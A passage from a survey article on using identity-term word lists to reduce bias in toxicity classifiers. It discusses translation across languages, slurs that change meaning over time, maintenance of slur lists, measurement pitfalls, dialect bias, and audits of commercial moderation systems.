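| Naive Bayes | 73.58 | 58.63 | 65.30 | 57.35 |

The support vector machine lost 21 points on the new collection and still lost 16 on the four groups it had trained on, so unfamiliar groups account for about a quarter of its loss. The share is about 5% for the random forest and 45% for naive Bayes. Parent and colleagues conclude that the change in groups is not the main source of difficulty, which is right for the first two classifiers but much less clear for naive Bayes.

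Adding a fifth of the new collection to the training data raised F1 to between 64.5 and 71.4. A small sample of labelled tweets from the new source therefore produced a much larger gain than the groups alone could explain. The study didn't use a word list, and it measured how well the classifiers detect hate, not how often they flag harmless mentions of a group. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that rewriting the list alone will repair most of the damage.

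### New languages

Attanasio and colleagues translated the Gab list into Italian with Google Translate and concluded from the result that simple translation is not an option. The subgroup AUC was 45.54 with the translated list, 47.30 for plain BERT with no correction and 48.59 with EAR. All three scores are worse than guessing, so their ranking means little. The translated list had the best weighted F1 on the same sentences, at 46.34, compared with 39.72 for plain BERT and 40.64 for EAR.

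The translated list did, if anything, less harm than the original. It lowered weighted F1 by 1.3 points on real Italian texts, while the original English list lowered it by 12 points on the English tweets about women. The experiment did not include a hand-written Italian list, so an engineer can't tell from it whether one would be worth paying for.

There is still good reason to expect a translated list to miss things. A program that matches exact words needs more forms in Italian than in English, because "black" can be *nero*, *nera*, *neri* or *nere* depending on whom it describes. Attanasio and colleagues kept both the masculine and the feminine forms, so missing gender probably doesn't explain their result. A more basic problem is that the English words came from the strongest signals on Gab, an American-oriented site. "Mexican" and "Democrat" are on the list because of what Gab users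 argue about, and neither has an obvious connection to Italian misogyny. Translating the 25 words would also not have produced *casalinga* (housewife) or *morosa* (a regional word for a girlfriend), which both appear in the Italian template sentences.

Insults are the hardest part of a list to translate. In Russian, *chekh* means a Czech, but it is also a derogatory word for a Chechen. A translated list would include it as an ordinary nationality, and the correction would then weaken the classifier's response to a slur. The example comes from the only Russian list with published tests. Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020), who worked for the social network VK, compiled its 214 words by hand for *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*. Many are not identity terms, including *korova* (cow), an insult about looks, as well as "IP", "admin" and a verb for coming after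 somebody, which they filed under threats.

They used the list in three ways:

- A language model wrote 25,000 extra comments, each beginning with a listed word, which they assumed to be harmless.
- During training, the program hid each listed word from the classifier half of the time.
- The classifier had to predict which category of listed word a comment contained, as well as whether the comment was toxic.

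The table shows a score that combines the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs; a score of 0.5 is roughly chance. Zueva and colleagues applied the list to 100,000 comments they had collected, a second Russian collection, and a small collection that mixes Russian and Ukrainian.

| Correction | Own comments | Second Russian collection | Russian and Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
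| Hiding listed words | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Generated comments | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Generated comments and hiding | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Zueva and colleagues attribute the weak result in the last column to the difference in language. Adding the generated comments helped on all three collections. Hiding the listed words as well gained a further 0.02 on both Russian collections but lost 0.03 on the mixed one. A Russian list leaves most Ukrainian words for the same groups visible, so the classifier may have lost useful evidence in Russian while still relying on identity words in Ukrainian. This is the closest result to a measured failure of a list across languages, but the mixed collection has only 2,000 texts, and each figure is an average of three runs.

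Some researchers now avoid translation by working with local people. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a paper from a European research project, describes bias tests based on forms of discrimination that participants in different European countries identified. The tests are for general language models, not toxicity classifiers, so they don't show that a locally written list corrects a classifier better than a translated one.

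### Later years

Words for groups can go from neutral to derogatory. The Polish word *murzyn* was long an ordinary term for a Black person. A user who reported a Facebook post containing it told the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that Poles now widely consider it derogatory. The Board asked Meta to add the word to its list of Polish slurs. An old Polish list of identity terms would treat the word as neutral, and a classifier trained with that list would learn to disregard it.

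Words unrelated to identity can also become insults. In Britain, "gammon" went from a kind of ham to a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and adds that some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic.

Reclaimed words change in the other direction, as people adopt slurs used against them. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of a post that reclaimed Arabic slurs. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more cases, including a drag queen in Greece who used a Greek slur for gay men about themselves on a podcast. These words are difficult for any list because the old use continues alongside the new one. A list that excludes slurs, as HolisticBias does, gives a classifier no correction for the drag queen's sentence, but a list that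 includes the slur may cause the classifier to miss the same word used as an insult.

People who want to avoid moderation can also replace the group's name with a code word. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as examples, and warn that a filter that looks for such words will mostly catch innocent texts. A classifier trained on posts from when these code words were in use could well learn to treat "Google" as a sign of hate, and a list of identity terms is unlikely to include that word. Extremist forums also have their own vocabulary. *IYKYK* (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and Incels, a misogynist forum, to test whether language models can interpret it.

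#### What happens to classifiers as their data age

These cases show that words change, but they don't show that a correction stops working. The usual experiment compares a random split of one collection, which mixes old and new texts in both training and testing, with a chronological split, which trains on the oldest texts and tests on the newest. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) did this for five collections in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using RoBERTa for English and versions of BERT for the other languages.

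| Collection | Period covered | F1, random division | F1, chronological division |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.26 | 66.33 |
| Italian tweets, immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.85 | 65.13 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.52 | 76.81 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.44 | 72.67 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.49 | 87.99 |

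The largest loss came mostly from a change in topic and had little to do with the names of groups. Many of the newest English tweets in that collection were about an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and abused two contestants, Kat and Andre, who barely appeared in the training data. The Chinese researchers had searched for general words about gender instead of current events, and performance on their collection barely fell over eight years.

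This evidence suggests that topics go out of date faster than words like "women". That favours lists written by hand from general knowledge over lists extracted from a classifier, which are more likely to contain topics people were arguing about at the time. The topics that include "Palestinians" and "feminist" appear in the English tweets almost only from 2015 onwards, so a detector run on the older tweets would probably have missed both words, but an attentive person could have listed them in 2013.

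Jin, Mu and colleagues also removed event words from the same English tweets. Removing the topic words that the classifier attended to most shrank the gap between the two divisions from 12.9 points to 9.9, mainly because results on the random division got worse. F1 on the newest tweets rose only from 74.71 to 75.03.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. For most models, F1 fell over time for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham, and miss newer ones.

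A simpler cause, judging by their own figures, is that hateful posts became much rarer in the sample. This lowers F1 for hateful posts even when a model's error rates stay the same. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, labelled every post harmless, so its F1 for harmless posts is 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*), where *h* is the share of posts that are harmless. That score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so *h* must have risen from about 50% to about 71%. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.63 on the 2022 posts, which leaves only 0.03 of the decline for changes in language to explain.

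Their more informative experiment used 341 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence replaces one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict for 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective for 2.9%, and six of the 20 models changed theirs for more than 10%. The coinages are general words like "doomscrolling", not names of groups, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a model would react to a new name for an old group.

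Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, studied words too new to appear in older lists. They built three test sets, one of slurs emerging among young people, one of established hate terms and one to check for overfitting (learning the training examples too literally). They compared three research classifiers and one commercial classifier on these sets and summarised the differences in a Youth Language Bias Score. Their remedy was to train a classifier further on youth language rather than write a list. The study covers only slurs in hateful speech, so it mainly concerns abuse that a classifier misses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, found that young people in China judge toxicity partly by who is speaking, which even an up-to-date word list could not record.

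None of these studies applies one list of identity terms to classifiers trained in successive years and measures the false positives. The claim that lists become outdated therefore rests on indirect evidence. The claim is plausible for slurs and code words, but much weaker for plain names such as "Muslim" or "deaf".

### Who keeps a list up to date

People can add new words to a list, but even HolisticBias, which its creators meant to keep extending, still had only about 600 terms a year later.

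Meta's slur lists are the best-documented case of lists that a company maintains. Unlike identity word lists, they specify which words the moderation system should act on, but they also depend on somebody noticing when a word's use changes. In Kenya, Meta banned the word "tugeges" in January 2024, more than a year after the 2022 elections. According to the Oversight Board, people had used the word during the elections in a way that might have qualified as a slur, but its use "quickly evolved". An automated system later deleted a user's comment for containing the word and put a strike on the account. Meta took the word off the list in mid-2025, after the Board had asked about it, and then restored the comment.

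Additions can also be slow. When the Oversight Board asked Meta to add *murzyn* to its Polish list, Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* listed the request as "Assessing Feasibility". The Board also told Meta to consult affected groups whenever it audits its slur lists, and in the Arabic case it had already asked the company to publish how it chooses the words for each country. Even Meta, with its resources, has trouble keeping such lists current, and a university group that published 25 words in 2020 has little reason to update its list.

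A new entry on a correction list has no effect until the engineer retrains the classifier, but retraining takes little computing. One run with the penalty of Kennedy and colleagues took Attanasio's team about seven hours on a single graphics card. Collecting fresh data takes more work. Jin, Mu and colleagues describe earlier work on Italian hate speech about immigrants, in which training texts from closer to the test period improved the classifier greatly and adding more texts did not. They also describe a list of words that gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020. The list was made to track change, and it helped a classifier trained on older and smaller data.

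An engineer who has to buy recent labelled texts anyway could use a program to update the list from them, as Bose and colleagues did with about 1,000 posts. This only works if the annotators know what the words now mean. Those who labelled the cooking-show tweets marked insults to Kat and Andre as sexist because they had seen the show.

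## What a word list cannot measure

Suppose an engineer corrects a classifier with a complete, current list of identity terms and then tests it on the same words. A good score would not prove that the classifier is fair, because the score depends on which words somebody chose for the test and does not measure how the classifier treats texts that contain none of them.

### Different lists give different scores

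Researchers often don't explain how they chose the words they use to measure bias. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers and traced the words to their sources where they could.

| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 |
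| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

Some papers used several sources, so the column adds up to more than 18. Re-using a list makes results easier to compare, but it also repeats the list's faults. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a text that merely mentions mothers will seem to link women with housework. Two lists of surnames, one meant to stand for Black people and the other for white people, both contain "Harris" and "Robinson". This pair scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well two lists can be told apart, while a pair for career and family scored 0.93.

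Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list matters. They trained word embeddings, which place similar words close together, on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies. They took six lists of words for women from five earlier papers and measured how close each list's average embedding was to that of a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results on the romance reviews but widely varying results on the history reviews, so conclusions about how history reviewers write about women could depend on which published list a researcher used.

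The six lists are not equally good, which explains some of the variation. One begins with "sister", "female" and "woman", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", which are stereotypically female jobs. But earlier researchers had published all six as ways to represent women. The scores also varied similarly in embeddings that Google had trained on news.

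The original code was not public, so van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiments from scratch. They could not match the original vocabulary sizes, but they reproduced most of the findings, and the lists of female words again gave very different scores.

#### How far this applies to classifiers

An embedding study averages a whole list into one point, which hides any odd word in it. A test of a toxicity classifier scores each word separately, so an engineer can spot outliers in the individual results. The choice of words still matters because the test covers only the words on the list and most reports summarise the results in one number.

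In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise identical sentences and compared the hate scores that commercial moderation services gave. For "gay", the score rose by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the broader LGBTQ+ label it rose by 0.05. Testing only the broader label would have revealed about a fifth of the bias measured for "gay".

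In the same audit, Google's service also flagged a very large share of harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping Muslim identity words into sentences had much less effect than that share would suggest. Hartmann and colleagues think related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives, and a swap test can't detect bias on words it doesn't swap.

### Testing on the words that were corrected

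Attanasio and colleagues warned that a correction looks better than it is when the engineer tests it on the same words used to make it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 50% of harmless sentences with "gay", 30% with "Muslim" and 40% with "deaf", and an engineer corrects only the first two. A test on those two words would miss the errors on "deaf".

| | "gay" | "Muslim" | "deaf" | False positive equality difference, two listed words | The same, all three words |
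|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0 | 0.47 |

The classifier now looks perfectly equal when tested on the engineer's own two words, but more than twice as unequal as before when tested on all three. Deaf people are no worse off than they were, but they are now far behind the other two groups, and the two-word test misses this gap because it leaves them out.

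Testing a classifier only on the words used to reduce its bias can greatly overstate the improvement. If Garg and colleagues had not also tested the 12 words they held back, they would have reported that almost all the bias was gone.

The obvious remedy is to hold some words back from the correction and test on those. They should include words for whole groups that the correction did not cover. If an engineer corrects "Muslims" and tests only on "Muslim", the correction may carry over from one word to the other and produce a good score that doesn't show how the classifier treats "deaf".

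Even careful auditors can miss a group this way. Hartmann and colleagues used 34 word pairs for their swap test, which produced 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from a collection of real posts. They report that the templates contain no examples about disability and the real posts contain too few, so they could draw no conclusion about that group. Dixon and colleagues' list includes three disability words, so the gap probably arose because none of the 34 pairs matched them. In another part of the same audit, disabled people were among the groups that the services treated worst.

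#### When one tool labels, filters and grades

The same problem arises on a larger scale when researchers use one classifier both to build a system and to judge it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues describe how this happened with Perspective:

1. Researchers used Perspective's scores as the labels for new toxicity datasets.
2. Developers used it to remove "toxic" text from the data on which they trained language models.
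3. Researchers then used it to grade the finished models.

If Perspective wrongly scores stories about coming out as toxic, the filter removes them from the language model's training data. Perspective then scores a model that avoids the subject as less toxic than one that discusses it normally. The paper argues that this loop amplifies errors, but it does not measure by how much.

A model's toxicity score may improve even if the model hasn't changed, because the classifier that scores it may have. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers version numbers to refer to. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to harmless and only 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

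### Bias in texts that name no group

The best-studied bias against a way of writing is against African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Zhou, Sap and colleagues studied this bias in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of which annotators had marked as abusive or hateful. A separate program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English.

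In this collection, the toxic label had a correlation of only 0.04 with harmless identity words such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim", but 0.41 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. Identity words appear in 4.4% of the tweets, which limits how high their correlation can be, but it would be about 0.28 if all of those tweets were labelled toxic. An engineer who corrected this classifier with a list of identity terms would have missed most of the problem, which was the association between dialect and the toxic label.

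A word list also captures dialect poorly. An engineer could add "bruh" or "yall", but a dialect includes distinctive spelling, grammar and word order too. The labels also contribute to the bias. The annotators judged each tweet without seeing who wrote it or what it replied to. Earlier research found that annotators are less likely to call a tweet in African American English toxic when they know which dialect it is in.

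#### Relabelling against debiasing

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the tweets and compared two kinds of correction. The first targets a known bias by training RoBERTa alongside a simple model whose only input is the estimated dialect. The simple model captures the link between dialect and label, so RoBERTa is less likely to learn it, and the simple model is discarded after training. The second kind requires no knowledge of the bias and trains RoBERTa on only a third of the tweets, selected by one of two methods. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, while a method based on "data maps" keeps the tweets whose correct labels are hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

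The researchers also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite each African American English tweet labeled toxic into English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. One such tweet complained about "a bad texter". GPT-3 changed "bruh" to "bro" and removed a mild vulgarity, and the tweet lost its toxic label. The procedure changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

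The researchers also ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. All figures are percentages.

| Version of RoBERTa | False positive rate, African American English | F1 for toxic tweets | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.84 | 92.33 | 7.24 | 12.61 |
| Paired with a dialect model | 16.07 | 92.26 | 7.50 | 12.55 |
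| AFLite | 16.84 | 91.94 | 7.32 | 11.64 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.71 | 92.61 | 6.36 | 11.67 |
| Corrected labels | 12.69 | 91.64 | 6.93 | 10.60 |

Relabelling cut the false positive rate on African American English by a quarter and narrowed the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 3.7. Training on the hardest tweets came within about a point of relabelling's false positive rate but left the gap almost unchanged. No method did better than relabelling on either measure.

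The margins are modest, however. If the 12,000 tweets matched the survey's participants by race, only a little over a thousand came from African American authors, so each rate in the last column is uncertain by about a percentage point. The comparison also assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Even after relabelling, the classifier flagged African American authors about 1.5 times as often as white authors.

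The 0.7-point loss in F1 may not be real. The test tweets have the same kind of faulty labels as the training tweets, so a classifier that correctly labels a harmless tweet non-toxic loses points if an annotator marked it toxic. The false positive rates have the same flaw, because a harmless tweet labeled toxic never counts as a false positive.

Some of the labels that GPT-3 helped to change were also wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommend hiring people who speak the dialect to do the labelling.

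#### Signs of who is speaking

Large language models are trained on far more varied text than the classifiers of 2021, but the way a message is written still affects how they classify it. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gave four models 3,000 sentences to classify as hateful or not. It then added signs of the speaker's identity, either by putting a label such as "The Indian person said" in front or by having a language model rewrite the sentence in British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American English. The table shows how often the classification changed, from the least affected group to the most.

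| Model | Verdicts changed by a label | Verdicts changed by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

GPT-4-turbo classified 99% of the original sentences correctly. If a rewritten sentence should get the same label as the original, changing about 10% of its answers lowers the model's accuracy to roughly 90%. A test that only inserted group names would have shown almost no effect of identity on this model.

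Many verdicts seem to have changed simply because the wording did, rather than because of bias against a group. British English changed GPT-4-turbo's verdict more often than African-American English did, 10.5% against 8.5%. Some rewriting also altered the meaning. In one example, the British version turned a threat to shoot children into a wish for a "bashing", and the model no longer called it hateful. The study did not include a control that reworded the sentences without adding a dialect. The direction of the changes is a clearer sign of bias. Among sentences that the models had first judged harmless, those rewritten in African-American or Jamaican English were more likely than the others to be judged hateful.

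Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached the same main conclusions in the published version of the study. In other tasks, though, a label can matter more than dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, asked models to associate people with character traits and to make decisions about them. The models were biased against dialect speakers in both tasks, and more so when the text stated that a person spoke a dialect than when the person wrote in it. An auditor therefore needs to test both explicit labels and dialect writing.

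### Do current moderation systems still over-flag identity terms?

Commercial services did so in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues collected the data for *Lost in Moderation*. They tested each service on ToxiGen, whose hate speech is mostly indirect and free of slurs, and on HateXplain, a collection of short and more explicit posts. They also read 928 false positives and recorded the probable cause of each. The last column adds up two of their categories: neutral sentences that mention a group, and factual statements, such as a report that Jews face discrimination.

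| Service | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen | Harmless texts flagged, HateXplain | False positives that are neutral or factual mentions of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 53% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 27% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 22% |

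OpenAI's figure for missed hate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, since its accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54%.

So between a fifth and a half of the false positives came from simply mentioning a group. Counter-speech, or replies that oppose hate, made up another 6% to 9%. Reclaimed words made up as much as 10%, depending on the service. In OpenAI's service, "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians" were among the five words that most strongly pushed harmless ToxiGen sentences towards "hate". It still had the least identity bias of the five services in the swap test.

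False positives alone are a poor measure of fairness. Perspective flagged hardly any harmless ToxiGen sentences, fewer than any other classifier compared, but it also missed three quarters of the hateful ones because it rarely detected abuse without obvious insults.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found the same problem across languages. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a plain keyword list to two recent moderation models, on pairs of harmful messages and harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. A system that can't read Arabic and flags nothing in it has a false positive rate of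 zero, so it appears to treat Arabic speakers perfectly while doing nothing to protect them from abuse.

The look-alikes include pairs from HateCheck, a public test suite, in which the same word appears in an attack and in a harmless sentence such as "We fought hard for queer rights." In 2021, four classifiers correctly labelled only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with swearing for emphasis. A template test set would miss this difference because it puts every word into the same sentences and includes no setting in which a slur is friendly.

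#### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Perspective and eight language models, four built for moderation and four general-purpose, on 300 posts that contain one of three slurs, for Black people, gay men and women. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether it used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory sense.

The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Nearly every system did worst on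 the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

Adding definitions helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved most. Its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers told it that reclaimed language breaks no rule. But a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have scored 0.74. The instruction lowered ShieldGemma's scores for derogatory posts as well, so the model became more lenient without getting much better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

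This small test used models from 2024 and may not describe the strongest models of late 2026. Better models still would not help a word list handle reclaimed slurs, because the right answer depends on the speaker and the word is the same whoever uses it.

Moderation models also disagree with one another, so whether "current systems" are biased depends on the system. Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard agreed only weakly with two other moderation models (0.34 and 0.30 on the same kind of scale), about half as much as those two agreed with each other. Llama Guard flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, but because it was the outlier of the three, an audit of it alone is a poor guide to the others.

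### What happens when Perspective closes

Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access to Perspective only until February 2026, and it will not help users move to another service when Perspective closes at the end of the year. Detoxify, the most popular open replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is another option, but the model behind it can change without notice while the name stays the same.

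Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers will be able to check old results against these scores, including how Perspective treated the identity terms in those texts. They won't be able to run new swap tests, which need scores for new sentences. If someone notices in 2027 that no earlier audit covered a particular group, they can find out how Perspective scored harmless sentences about that group only if those sentences are among the saved texts.
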